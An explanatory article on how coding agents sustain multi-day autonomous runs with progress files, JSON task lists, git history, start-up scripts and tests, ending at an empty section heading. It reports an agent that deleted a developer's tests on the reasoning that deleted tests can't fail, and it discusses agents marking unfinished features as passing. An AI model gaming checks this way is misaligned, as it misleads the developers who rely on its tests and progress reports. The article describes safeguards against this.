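# Multi-day autonomous coding runs sustained by progress files and git history

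## Why a coding run that lasts days needs a written record

A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing files and running commands. Developers now let these agents build software unattended for many hours or even days. In September 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* that it had seen its new model stay focused on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. Anthropic said the model spent those hours building an entire application with little supervision (Nolan, 2025, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*).

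A language model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, and 30 hours of programming produces far more than that. In the runs that developers have described in any detail, the agent handles this mostly by keeping notes. It writes down in files what the software must do, which tasks remain, and what it has tried, and it saves each change to the code with git, a program that records the history of a project. The agent begins later stretches of work by reading these notes and the git history.

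### How a coding agent works

On its own, a language model turns text into more text. To make it an agent, a developer puts it inside a program that runs a loop. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes Ark, a small agent built to show the parts, whose central loop takes 18 lines of Python. The program sends the model its standing instructions, the task and an account of what has happened so far. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request for the program to do something on the local machine, such as list the files in a folder, read a file, search for a phrase or run the tests. The program does it, adds the output to its record and sends the model the updated text. The loop repeats until the model returns a request to finish or the program reaches its limit on rounds.

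The model stores nothing between requests, so the program must rebuild and resend all the text the model needs each time. The context window is the maximum size of this text, measured in tokens, which are word fragments of roughly four characters each.

Resending the full history at every step gets expensive, because the total number of tokens sent grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the history is only 100,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the program has sent about 5 million in total. Providers can store the processed form of the history's unchanged beginning, which saves much of the cost but frees no room in the context window. Ark instead sends only its four most recent steps, plus a short automatic summary of which files it has read, what it has searched for and whether it has run the tests. That was enough for the ten small maintenance jobs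 Valente gave it, which took about seven tool calls and 23 seconds per task. At the same pace, a 30-hour run would make more than 30,000 tool calls, and the four most recent steps would cover very little of that work.

A session is one stretch of agent work that begins with an empty conversation. A run is all the sessions spent on one project without a person taking over. A run can contain many sessions. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) mentions an Anthropic project in which Claude needed roughly 2,000 sessions to write a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) that could compile the Linux kernel.

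The harness is everything around the model that starts it, gives it input, checks its work and restarts it. It can be as small as a shell loop. Anthropic has published one that starts Claude on the next task whenever it finishes the last, because otherwise the agent would solve part of a big problem and then stop to wait for a person. Harnesses also date quickly because, as *Scaling Managed Agents* notes, each one contains its builders' assumptions about what the model cannot do unaided, and those assumptions become outdated as models improve.

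### How quickly the window fills

Context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens to 1 million in four years, by the count of Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *STRATUM*. Real codebases are still bigger. The same researchers counted the tokens in six well-known open-source projects, including documentation and configuration files:

| Project | Tokens | Compared with a 1-million-token window | Compared with a 200,000-token window |
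|---|---|---|---|
| Django (web framework) | 6.2 million | 6.2 times | 31 times |
| scikit-learn (machine-learning library) | 4.8 million | 4.8 times | 24 times |
| Redis (database) | 4.7 million | 4.7 times | 23.5 times |
| Vue core (web interface framework) | 1.5 million | 1.5 times | 7.5 times |
| Flask (small web framework) | 270,000 | 0.27 times | 1.35 times |
| requests (library for web requests) | 150,000 | 0.15 times | 0.75 times |

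The table somewhat overstates the problem, because fixing a bug in Django doesn't require having all of Django in view. Sehgal and colleagues examined 752 bug fixes from three of these projects and found that the median fix changed two files. In Django, the edited files, the files they import and the files that import them typically totaled about 115,000 tokens, which fits even in the smaller window. That estimate leaves out configuration and the programmer's knowledge of how the system behaves when it runs, so the true need is probably higher, but it is far below 6 million.

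An agent that builds an application from scratch starts without a large codebase, but its context window still fills with the files it opens, test reports, error messages and abandoned ideas. In *Long-running Agents*, the software engineer Addy Osmani writes that he expects no window on any developer's roadmap to hold a 24-hour run. He adds that models get steadily worse as the window fills, well before it reaches its limit. If he's right about that, an agent has reason to keep its context short even when there is space left.

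### What a new session knows

A bigger context window would solve only part of the problem, because each window covers a single session. When that session ends, whether because the agent finishes its task, the window fills up or the machine shuts down, the next one starts without the conversation. It has only what the model learnt in training and whatever the harness gives it.

*Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (Anthropic, 2025) compares a coding run that lasts days to a software project whose engineers take turns, each starting with no memory of what the previous one did. Each new engineer is competent, knows the programming language and has seen many login pages. But she doesn't know that this project's login page is half finished, that her predecessor had a reason for choosing one database over another, or that the obvious fix for the bug in front of her has already failed.

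Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a loop over many context windows with little more than a request to build a clone of claude.ai, the company's chat site. The agent tended to attempt the whole application at once and ran out of context in the middle of a feature. In the next session, the agent found half-written code with no explanation, had to guess what had happened, and spent much of its time getting the basic application to work again.

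Unlike half-written code, a failed attempt often leaves no trace in the code, because the agent has deleted it. Mishra-Sharma, who used Claude to write a program that solves equations describing the early universe, therefore had Claude keep a log that included failed approaches and why they failed. One sample entry lists a numerical method that did not work for the equations and the method that replaced it. Mishra-Sharma warns that without such entries, Claude will repeat the same failed approaches in later sessions.

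*Solving Anthropic Memory Gaps in Long-Running Agents*, a critical blog post from flyingpenguin, objects to the comparison with shifts because a shift handover passes work between people with the same role. It describes the first session in Anthropic's harness as more like a parent, since that session sets the project's norms and decides what counts as done. That is a fair description of the first session, and it affects how much weight the session's decisions carry later. But later sessions still need a written record, because they can follow the first session's rules only if they can read them.

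Harnesses commonly handle a full context window in one of two ways. Compaction replaces earlier conversation with a summary so the same session can continue. A context reset ends the session and starts a new one that has only what the agent wrote down.

### Git and automated tests

Programmers used git long before coding agents existed, and they still use it mainly to work together without overwriting one another's changes. A repository is a project folder together with its recorded history. A commit is a saved state of the project with a message describing the change, and the log lists the commits in order. A diff shows which lines differ between two states. If someone changes `return 1` to `return 2`, the diff shows the old line with a minus sign and the new line with a plus. Reverting a commit adds a new commit that undoes its changes, so the mistake and its correction both stay in the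 history. A branch is a separate line of commits where an agent can try something risky without disturbing the main version. Git is useful to an agent with no memory because all of this is stored on disk, outside the model, where any later session can read it with a single command. Mishra-Sharma told Claude to commit after every meaningful unit of work, partly so that no work would be lost if the computing allocation ran out mid-session.

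An automated test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program on a known input and checks that the result is right. A collection of tests is called a test suite. When nobody is watching, tests are the main way for an agent to check that its code works, and for a later session to check that the code it inherited still does. Mishra-Sharma therefore also tells the agent to run the tests before every commit and never commit code that breaks a test that used to pass. But code can pass the tests an agent sees and still be wrong. Valente kept some tests hidden from Ark and ran them only after it had finished. Ark solved eight of the ten tasks, and in both failures its code had passed all the visible tests. In one, Ark had renamed a function without updating every place that used the old name.

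### Hours of running and hours of human work

People quote three quite different durations when they talk about long runs, and it's easy to mistake one for another.

A run's wall-clock length is the time from start to finish, including idle periods. Mishra-Sharma's solver took "a few days". An earlier account of the same project, Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), says the agent didn't run continuously and needed several restarts.

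A session lasts from an empty conversation to its end. Compaction can extend it well past the point where the context window first fills. Some harnesses run many agents in parallel, as Anthropic's did in the compiler project, so dividing the length of the run by the number of sessions doesn't give the length of a session.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for new models, which measures how hard a task is by how long a skilled person would need to do it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates it. METR pays experienced professionals to do most of the tasks in its collection and records how long they take. It then has the agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance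 of success is one half. METR says explicitly that this is not the length of time an agent can act on its own. The time an agent spends on a task has no fixed relation to the human time, though agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A model's reported run length can far exceed its time horizon. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran for more than 30 hours, but METR's 50% time horizon for the model was 113 minutes, according to figures in a forum thread, *tdko's shortform*. The thread gives 80 minutes for the earlier Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic said could work alone for seven hours. Between the two models, the reported run length more than quadrupled while the time horizon rose by about 40%.

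Sonnet 4.5 can work for 30 hours even though METR's curve predicts that it will fail about half of the tasks that take a person 113 minutes. If the model works four times as fast as a person, each of those tasks takes it about 28 minutes, and a 30-hour run has room for more than sixty of them. METR doesn't count a series of separate jobs as one long task, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour problems. The parts of an application are more connected than that, since each feature has to fit with the others, but an agent with a good task list can still build it a piece at a time.

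A run can also be long just because the model is slow. A participant in the thread complained that any model would "work continuously" for 30 hours if someone throttled it enough. That's a bit unfair to Anthropic, which never claimed that the run equalled 30 hours of human work. But its claim was hard to judge because the company gave no specific details of the tasks, as Edwards (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic says its new AI model “maintained focus” for 30 hours*.

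METR's tasks could not have confirmed a 30-hour time horizon. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the collection that METR (2026) introduced in January take a person eight hours or more. When METR added a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

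## The setup session: specification, task list and first commit

An agent that builds a large application one piece at a time needs a list of the pieces. In the harness Justin Young described for Anthropic in November 2025, the agent spends its first session writing that list and setting up the project, and leaves most of the programming to later sessions.

Anthropic built the harness after seeing two failures in its attempts to have Claude clone claude.ai. First, the agent tended to attempt everything at once. Compaction didn't fix this because the summary didn't always preserve clear enough instructions. Second, later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that some features already worked and declare the job done.

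The request largely explains both. "Build a clone of claude.ai" sets no intermediate stopping points, so the agent has no particular reason to stop after one feature. It also doesn't describe the finished product. An agent that starts a session and finds a working chat page can't tell from the code what is still missing, because unstarted features leave no trace there.

Anthropic calls the agent in the first session the "initializer" and the agent in every later session the "coding agent". According to a footnote, the two have the same system prompt, tools and overall harness, and differ only in their opening prompt. If a harness can already restart an agent, adding a setup session therefore takes only one more prompt.

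### What the first session reads and writes

*YOUR ROLE* (2026), a setup prompt in Mike Swanson's claudetools repository, follows the same design as Anthropic's post but sets an order for the setup work, which the post leaves open. The agent first reads the whole specification, `app_spec.txt`. It then writes the task list and a start-up script, makes the first git commit and creates the project's folders. If time remains, it may start on the most important features. It writes the progress file before its context fills up.

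The start-up script, `init.sh`, installs the application's dependencies, starts its servers and prints its address. Without the script, every new session would have to work out how to run the application. Anthropic lists the time agents lost this way among the four common failures that its harness addresses.

Each session logs what it did in the progress file, `claude-progress.txt`. The file is short at this stage, but it can already hold some information. *Initializer Agent Prompt*, another open-source setup prompt, has the first session record how to start the server and run the tests, how many features there are at each priority level, any known limitations, and which feature to build first.

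The first commit records which files the setup session added, so later sessions can see everything that has changed since. Anthropic wants every session to end with code in a "clean state", meaning that a developer could begin a new feature without first cleaning up earlier work. *Initializer Agent Prompt* turns this into a checklist for the setup session: the code compiles, the tests pass, the server starts, and the task list is valid JSON. Passing tests mean little at this stage, because the prompt's sample test checks that true equals true, which confirms only that the testing software runs.

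walkinglabs' *Initializer Agent Playbook* asks for the same files and adds a file of standing instructions, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. It also has the first session define a standard way of verifying the work, so that later sessions don't each invent their own.

### One entry in the task list

For the claude.ai clone, the initializer expanded the one-sentence request into more than 200 features. It stored them as JSON, a text format in which every piece of data has a named field. Anthropic published this entry as a sample:

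| Field | Content in the sample | Use |
|---|---|---|
| `category` | "functional" | Separates what the application does from other requirements, such as how it looks |
| `description` | "New chat button creates a fresh conversation" | States the requirement as something a user would notice |
| `steps` | Open the main interface and click the button; check that a new conversation exists, that the chat area shows its welcome state and that the sidebar lists the conversation | Describes how to test the feature |
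| `passes` | `false` | Records whether the feature has passed its test |

The entry doesn't specify how the agent should implement the button. Its steps are plain-English instructions for an agent operating a browser. No program can run them as written, so the agent itself must judge whether the feature passes.

Every entry starts with `passes` set to false, which is accurate on the first day because nothing exists yet. This default matters more in later sessions, when an agent finds a half-built application. The agent doesn't have to guess how much remains, because any untested feature still counts as unfinished. Marking a missing feature as passing is a worse mistake than leaving a working one marked as failing, because it gives agents in later sessions no reason to look at the feature again, while checking a working feature wastes only a few minutes.

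The long list also helps prevent the first failure, in which the agent attempts too much at once. With 200 small entries, Anthropic could tell each later session to work on a single feature, which it says was crucial.

Anthropic reports these results as observations. The post does not include the number of runs, the number of features the clone ended up with, or a comparison with the same harness without a task list. Anthropic also introduced the list together with the one-feature rule, the progress notes and browser testing, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the list. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had "previously shown" that harness design has a substantial impact on long coding runs, and went on to describe this harness. "Shown" is too strong for what the November post contains. The project was a web application, and Anthropic says it optimised the demonstration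 for that kind of work.

### Why JSON, and why only one field may change

Anthropic chose JSON after experimenting, because the model was less likely to inappropriately change or overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown file (ordinary text with simple marks for headings and lists). Anthropic gives no figures or explanation for this. One plausible reason is that a Markdown list looks like prose, which models often rewrite, while JSON looks like data. JSON also lets the harness count the passing entries without using the model.

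Other developers disagree about the format. *Proposal* discusses whether SpecKit, a tool that generates specification and task files, should switch to JSON. One user reports excellent results from converting task lists to JSON. A stronger model wrote the plan, two instances of a cheaper model worked through it overnight, and the new feature had one minor bug. Another user objects that a specification has to be easy for people to read and that Markdown is ideal for that. Anthropic's published code accommodates both views by keeping the specification as ordinary text and using JSON only for the task list.

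Later sessions may change only the `passes` field. The prompt states in strong terms that removing or editing tests is unacceptable because it could lead to missing or faulty features. An agent that can edit the list could finish much more easily by removing or changing tests than by writing the software. *that time it tried to delete all my tests* (2026) is a developer's account of an agent that did this with real tests, reasoning that deleted tests can't fail.

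That developer decided against blocking edits to the test files, thinking it would do more harm than good, and had found that models are bad at obeying rules that begin with "don't" or "never". The developer instead solved the problem by adding a line to the agent's standing instructions saying that the only thing worse than a failing test is a loss of test coverage, and the problem never came back. This is one person's experience, but it's a reason to doubt that a prohibition in a prompt is enough by itself. Anthropic's rule is a prohibition, though it at least comes with a reason.

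A task list is easier to protect than a test file because later sessions have only one legitimate edit to make. Bernstein's *Feature contract* describes a stricter version, in which every entry includes a check that a computer can run, and an agent may mark the entry as passing only if that check finishes without an error. The software also records a hash of the list, a short code computed from its contents, so that any change to an entry can be detected. According to SourcePulse's *cwc-long-running-agents*, a later Anthropic demonstration also adds stricter controls. It uses hooks, small scripts that run before an agent's action and can block it, to stop the agent from declaring success without evidence.

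These measures prevent an agent from weakening the list, but somebody still has to write good checks. If a check written in the setup session passes whenever the page loads, a hash will protect it just as well as it would a good check.

### The published quickstart

Anthropic released example code with the post. *Autonomous Coding Agent Demo*, a fork (an independently maintained copy) of that code, shows how small the harness is. The user describes the application in `app_spec.txt` and runs one command. A Python program then uses one prompt for the setup session and another for every later session, pausing three seconds between sessions. The user can stop it at any time and continue later with the same command, because the task list and commits are saved on disk. Osmani thinks a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a shell script and a JSON file.

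Because nobody is watching the agent, the code also limits what it can do. Commands run in an isolated environment, file operations can't reach outside the project folder, and the harness blocks any command that isn't on a short approved list.

The README warns that the first session takes several minutes to write 200 test cases, during which the program may appear to have frozen. Each later session takes 5 to 15 minutes, and the full application takes "many hours". If every session completed one feature, 200 features would take between 17 and 50 hours. A version of the demo packaged for PyPI, the public index of Python software, has the same title, *Autonomous Coding Agent Demo*, and the same timings. Its example of pausing and resuming shows 15 of 203 features complete after ten sessions. At that rate, the whole list would take about 135 sessions, or 11 to 34 hours, although the example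 may be only an illustration.

For a faster demo, the README suggests asking for 20 to 50 features instead.

### How the variants store their tasks

Developers have kept the basic design but changed where the task list is stored and what it contains. *AIDD-C*, another descendant of the quickstart, extends it to work on existing codebases.

| Harness | Where the list is | Number of entries | How an entry gets marked as done |
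|---|---|---|---|
| *Autonomous Coding Agent Demo* | `feature_list.json` | 200 | The agent changes `passes` |
| PyPI version of the demo | `feature_list.json` | 200 | As above, with a second field, `qa_validated`, for a separate testing agent |
| *AIDD-C* | `feature_list.json`, in a folder for the harness's own files | 200 | The agent changes `passes`; a separate status can be open, in progress, resolved or deferred |
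| *YOUR ROLE* | SQLite database | Fixed in advance: about 150, 250 or 400 and up, depending on complexity | The agent calls a tool that marks the feature as passing |
| *Initializer Agent Prompt* | `prd.json`, outside git | No set number | The harness first checks that any test files named in the entry exist |

The database in *YOUR ROLE* saves room in the context window. Anthropic's sample entry is roughly 100 tokens long, so reading a list of 200 such entries would use about 20,000 tokens per session, a tenth of a 200,000-token window. With the database, the agent can retrieve only the next feature. But git can't show a readable diff of a database file, so it's harder for a person to see what changed in the list and when.

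*YOUR ROLE* also specifies the most about what the list must cover. It requires tests from 20 categories, including access control, time zones, double clicks and two users editing the same record. Some tests must check that the agent hasn't filled a page with invented records and called the feature finished. For these, the agent creates a record with an unmistakable name, checks that it appears, reloads the page and checks again. The minimums for a simple application add up to 160, but the prompt gives the total as 150 and requires exactly the number of features specified, so an agent told to write 150 can't follow both rules.

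*Initializer Agent Prompt* is for the "Ralph Wiggum" technique, which restarts an agent in a loop. The entries in its task list have more fields than Anthropic's. One field lists the features that must be built first, so that a session doesn't build a to-do list's delete button before there is a way to create a to-do. Another gives the reason if a feature is blocked. The prompt also includes examples of good and bad entries: creating an account with an email address and password is fine, "Implement all authentication" is too broad, and "Make it look nice" isn't testable.

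This variant keeps the task list and progress file out of git to separate them from the project's code, so the list has no version history. If one session marks a feature as passing and a later one reverts the code, git won't restore the old mark, and the list will be wrong until an agent corrects it. The check on test files is also weak, since a test file can exist and still fail.

*AIDD-C* handles software that already exists, so its first session analyses the code, infers a specification if there isn't one, and writes a task list in which the existing features already count as passing. This gives up the protection of starting every entry as failing. A specification inferred from code can also turn a bug into a requirement, because the code shows what the program does, which may not be what its owner wanted.

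### What the list leaves out

Even when the harness protects the list, it is still one model's interpretation of the request. For the claude.ai clone, the model expanded a one-sentence request into more than 200 requirements. If it had omitted the ability to delete old conversations, each later session would still have picked an unfinished feature from the list and built it. Eventually every entry would pass, but users would have no way to delete a conversation.

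The rule against editing makes such an omission harder to repair. If later sessions may change only the `passes` field, they can't add a missing entry even when they notice the gap. They also can't correct an entry based on a misunderstanding, so they will build and test it as written.

A written specification offers some protection against errors in the task list. The quickstart copies `app_spec.txt` into the project folder, so a person or a later session can compare the two. But Anthropic's steps for starting a session cover the progress notes, the git log and the task list, and don't mention rereading the specification. If the request was a single sentence, there is little to compare the list with.

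The harness's progress count has the same weakness. If 180 of 200 entries pass, the agent has completed 90% of the list, which may be more or less than 90% of what the user asked for. The prompt sets the total at 200 regardless of the application. Someone who follows the README's advice and asks for 50 features could reach 100% on the same specification with a quarter as many checks. Each entry also counts equally, whether it covers logging in or the colour of a button.

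The setup session is a poor place to save money, because a later session can fix a badly written feature if the task list describes it correctly, but is unlikely to build a feature that isn't on the list. Yet *AIDD-C* suggests the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 for setup and Sonnet 4.5 for coding when cost matters, and even its "maximum quality" configuration uses Sonnet for setup and the stronger Opus 4.5 for coding. Using the stronger model for setup instead would make at least as much sense.

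Checklists like the one in *YOUR ROLE* help with omissions common to many applications, such as time zones, but they can't supply requirements specific to one project. *Initializer Agent Prompt* has the best safeguard for those in any of these designs, which is to suggest that the user review and adjust the list before the loop starts. Reading 200 entries at 15 seconds each takes 50 minutes, which is short compared with a run that may last 17 to 50 hours.

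## One working session, from reading the notes to handing over

After the setup session, the harness starts the coding agent repeatedly with the same prompt. In each session, the agent reviews the project's progress, checks that the application still works, builds one feature, tests it and writes notes for the next session. Anthropic's November post gives the opening and closing steps. Swanson (2026), in *coding_prompt.template.md*, adapts the quickstart's prompt for these sessions and adds the steps in between, for a total of ten.

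### Finding out where things stand

The agent first runs `pwd`, a command that prints the current folder, because it may edit files only in that folder. An agent in the wrong folder could fail to find the notes, conclude that nobody has started the project, and start it again. Anthropic describes some of these opening steps as very basic but finds them useful.

Next the agent reads the progress file and the last 20 commit messages, one line each. If it skips this, it has to work out from the code alone what its predecessor was doing, which cost sessions in Anthropic's first attempts a lot of time. Each record can also fill gaps in the other. A session that ran out of context before writing its notes may still have committed its code, while the notes can describe an experiment that the agent never committed. The routine in walkinglabs' *Coding Agent Startup Flow* has the agent read only five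 commits, which covers the last few sessions at one or two commits per session.

The agent then reads the task list and picks the most important unfinished feature. Without the list, it may see a half-built application and call it complete. Swanson's version never shows the agent the whole list. One tool returns the number of passing features, another returns the next feature to build, and to save tokens, the prompt forbids fetching the rest. But an agent designing the message store then can't see that message editing comes forty entries later. Swanson partly makes up for this by having every session read the full specification, which isn't in Anthropic's list of steps.

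### Testing what the last session left

The agent runs `init.sh` to start the application, so it doesn't have to work out how. The script doesn't guarantee that the app works, because a server can start normally while the login button does nothing. Artem Bredikhin, a practitioner quoted in InfoQ (2026), therefore overstates what the script does when he says it ensures that every session starts with a working app.

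The agent therefore tests the application before changing it. For the claude.ai clone, it used a tool called Puppeteer to control a web browser, open a new chat, send a message and check that a reply arrived. Programmers call this a smoke test, a quick check that the main function works. Anthropic expects that an agent would probably make any existing fault worse if it went straight to a new feature. It would also have trouble finding the fault. For example, if an earlier session broke message sending and the agent is now adding a way to edit sent messages, it will naturally look for the bug in its new code when nothing appears on the screen.

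If the test fails, walkinglabs and Swanson both require the agent to repair the application before adding anything. Swanson also has the agent set the broken feature back to `"passes": false`, so the count of finished features can go down.

Small faults add up quickly over a long run. Orimo, Kurata and colleagues (2025), who describe a coding agent for multi-day scientific projects in *PARC*, calculate that an agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right has about a 37% chance of getting 100 steps right in a row. At the same rate, the chance of getting 200 features right would be 13%. These figures assume that nobody repairs errors along the way, but the test at the start of each session gives the agent a chance to repair them.

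But the test covers very little of the application. Swanson prompts the agent to test one or two of the most central finished features and gives it a tool that returns up to three finished features at random. If 100 features are marked as passing and one is broken, three random picks have a 3% chance of including it, so finding it this way would take about 33 sessions on average. Checking every entry in Anthropic's task list in a browser each time would take too long, but automated tests could check far more of the application.

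### Building one feature and using it

The agent now builds only the feature it chose, so that it doesn't run out of context with several features half written. According to Swanson's prompt, completing one feature is enough for a session.

It also stops the agent from avoiding hard features. If the entry is "User can filter flashcards by difficulty level" and there is no flashcard page yet, the agent must build the page too, and may also have to create the database table behind it. The amount of work in "one feature" therefore varies. Listing each feature after the ones it depends on avoids much of this extra work. The agent may skip a feature only for a reason outside its control, such as a missing password for a payment service.

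Claude then tests the feature. Without explicit instructions, it would run unit tests, which check one small part of the code, or send requests directly to the server with the `curl` command. Anthropic found that Claude could still miss that a feature didn't work from end to end. For example, a server may store a message sent with `curl` even though the Send button on the page isn't connected to anything. When Claude had browser tools and was told to test as a human user would, it found bugs that it couldn't see from the code. Anthropic calls the improvement dramatic but gives no figures.

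Some bugs still got through. Claude couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes through Puppeteer, and features that relied on them tended to be buggier. Swanson's browser tools include one for handling these boxes, so better tools can probably fix this problem.

Swanson also adds a long checklist that the agent must complete before marking a feature as passing. The agent must confirm that logged-out visitors can't reach protected pages, that new data is still there after a reload, and that the browser reports no errors. It also searches the code for words that suggest invented data, such as `mockData` and `placeholder`. The search will flag plenty of good code, because `placeholder` is also the HTML name for the hint text in a form field.

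The agent may change `passes` to true only after these checks, since later sessions will rarely look at the feature again. In a 2026 course, Anthropic advises always giving Claude a way to verify its work, such as tests or screenshot comparisons. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, sets a stricter standard, under which an agent's report can only submit work for checking, and someone else must observe the evidence before the work counts as complete. Anthropic's November harness doesn't meet that standard, because the agent that wrote the feature also tests it and marks it as passing.

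### The clean state

Every later session must leave the code in the same "clean state" as the setup session did. Anthropic defines this as code fit to merge into the project's main branch. Such code has no major bugs and is orderly and well documented, so a developer could start a new feature straight away.

A session can meet the definition without finishing its feature. An agent that is running short of context can remove the half-built part, or switch it off and describe it in the notes. It mustn't leave the application broken without recording why.

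In Anthropic's experiments, the best way to get this behaviour was to ask the agent to commit its work with a descriptive message and summarise it in the progress file. Swanson tells the agent to do its closing tasks before the context window fills up, since an agent that uses its last tokens on code will have none left for the notes. Unfortunately, Swanson also tells the agent in the same prompt that it has "unlimited time" and should take as long as it needs, which may be true of the whole run but not of a single session, which is limited by the context window.

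The order of the closing steps matters too. In Swanson's prompt, the agent marks the feature as passing, then commits the code, then updates the progress file. If the machine shuts down between marking and committing, the task list shows a finished feature whose code was never committed. When the task list is a file in the repository, the agent can avoid this mismatch by putting the code, the mark and the notes into one commit.

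### A bad progress entry and a good one

Here are two invented entries for the same session on a chat application. The bad one reads:

```
Session 108
Added search. Works well apart from a small bug, probably the database.
Also cleaned things up. Carry on with the remaining features.
```

The good one reads:

```
Session 108, 14:20. Feature 87: search past conversations
State: 86 of 200 features pass. init.sh, login and sending a message work.
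Checked in browser: searching "invoice" lists the right conversations,
  also after a reload.
Still broken: searching "don't" gives a server error.
  Feature 87 stays at passes: false.
Switched the search box off in settings.js. Rest of the app unaffected.
Tried and dropped: searching inside the browser.
  The page froze with 500 conversations.
Guess, not tested: the apostrophe breaks the query in search.js.
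Next: fix the apostrophe, switch search back on, retest feature 87.
```

The bad entry mixes what the agent saw with what it guessed. A later session could read "works well" and mark the feature as passing, or read "probably the database" and spend its ten minutes rebuilding the database. The good entry records the search that worked and the one that failed, so the next agent can repeat both. It also includes the suspicion about the apostrophe, which may save time, labeled so that the next agent knows to check it before acting on it.

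Without the line about searching inside the browser, a later agent that finds the server search slow might move the search into the browser and freeze the page again. The last line gives the next session a specific place to start, whereas "carry on with the remaining features" would only repeat what the task list already implies.

Developers differ somewhat on what a session should hand over. Swanson asks for the session's accomplishments, the tests completed, any issues found or fixed, the next task and the current count of passing features, but not abandoned approaches. In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), two members of Anthropic's Applied AI team, include abandoned approaches in a timestamped log of what the agent tried, what bug turned up, what fix it applied and whether the fix worked. They keep a separate document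 that describes the project and its file structure. Orimo and colleagues pass on where each task stored its output, its outcome, how to use its code and the format of its data, so that a later agent can use the results without reading the large logs behind them.

Every later session reads the file, so more detailed entries take up more of the context window. The good entry above is roughly 150 tokens long. After 250 sessions, a file of such entries would hold nearly 40,000 tokens, about a fifth of a 200,000-token window, so someone eventually has to trim the old ones. The notes on failed approaches are the most worth keeping.

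### How ten-minute sessions become a 30-hour run

If a project has 200 features and each session lasts ten minutes, the middle of the quickstart's range, completing one feature per session takes 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. If one session in five goes entirely to repairs instead, the run needs 250 sessions and takes about 42 hours. The quickstart's three-second pauses between sessions add less than 15 minutes.

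The opening routine takes more time. If reading the notes and testing the application take two minutes per session, they use more than eight of the 42 hours. A developer could save some of that time by giving each session two features, but the session would be more likely to run out of context partway through the second.

A "30-hour run" can therefore be a chain of 180 ten-minute sessions, none of which has to keep track of more than one feature. Other 30-hour runs can be structured differently. Wilson mentions some with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but doesn't say how many sessions they contained. Sessions can also be longer. Prabaker reports that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, worked coherently on one build for two hours without being given features one at a time.

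### Do standing instruction files help?

Coding agents commonly load a project's standing instructions, `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, at the start of every session. These instructions, such as how to run the tests, stay the same between sessions, while the progress file changes every time. The sample in walkinglabs' *AGENTS.md* sets out the startup routine and refers the agent to the progress file for the "latest verified state and next step".

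Developers sometimes mix standing instructions with notes on current work. Osmani's *Self-Improving Coding Agents* treats `AGENTS.md` as the main file for carrying knowledge from one iteration to the next. That works for a discovery like "the tests need a running database". But a note that search fails on apostrophes may be out of date within ten minutes, and in a file of standing instructions it's likely to remain after the bug is fixed.

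In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether standing instruction files help agents complete programming tasks. They gave four combinations of agent and model 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known ones whose developers had written such a file. The agents worked without a file and with a model-generated one, and in the lesser-known projects they also worked with the developers' file. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, while generated files lowered it by 0.5% in the well-known projects and 2% in the others. All three differences were small enough to be due to chance. Generated files also raised costs by 20% in the well-known projects and 23% in the others, and the developers' files raised them by up to 19%.

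The agents did follow the files. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. But descriptions of the project's layout didn't help them reach the relevant code in fewer steps. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend writing down only requirements that agents can't already find in the project's README.

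Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared three conditions in 288 runs. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and OpenAI's Codex 17, all from three Python projects, with three attempts at each task in each condition. Hidden tests decided whether an attempt succeeded:

| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 24 of 45 (53%) | 30 of 51 (59%) |
| Whole file in the prompt | 25 of 45 (56%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
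| Pages by topic, to open when needed | 25 of 45 (56%) | 27 of 51 (53%) |

By itself, this is weak evidence that the files make no difference. In Khatri's own simulation, a study of this size detected even a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time. The near misses are more informative. In one, the agent had learnt the relevant rule from the code but applied it wrongly, and in another it built the whole optimisation but introduced a bug. More background information wouldn't obviously have prevented either mistake.

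In one project, the file did seem to change how Claude worked. It warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt. With the file in the prompt it did so 2.44 times, and with the topic page 1.67 times, and attempts took about 34 minutes instead of 45. Khatri found this pattern only after the fact, in a handful of tasks, and Codex didn't speed up, so the evidence is tentative. The pattern fits an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues, which, according to Khatri, found that `AGENTS.md` files reduced running time and output.

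Neither experiment tested a progress log. Every task started from an existing project and fit into a single session. Gloaguen and colleagues removed the git history from their own 138 tasks, and Khatri blocked the agents from committing. Agents in these conditions could learn most of what they needed from the code, but an agent that joins a project at session 108 also needs to know what earlier agents tried and abandoned.

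Some of the findings probably carry over. If agents follow what they read, a wrong statement in a progress file can mislead the next session, which is a good reason to label guesses. If layout descriptions don't help agents find their way around, the project description that Prabaker and Wilson recommend may be worth more to a person taking over the work than to the next agent. A log can't prevent the programming mistakes in Khatri's near misses. For now, the evidence that progress logs help comes from developers' own accounts. Neither Anthropic's post nor the talk compares a run that had a log with one that didn't.

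## What git history adds to the notes

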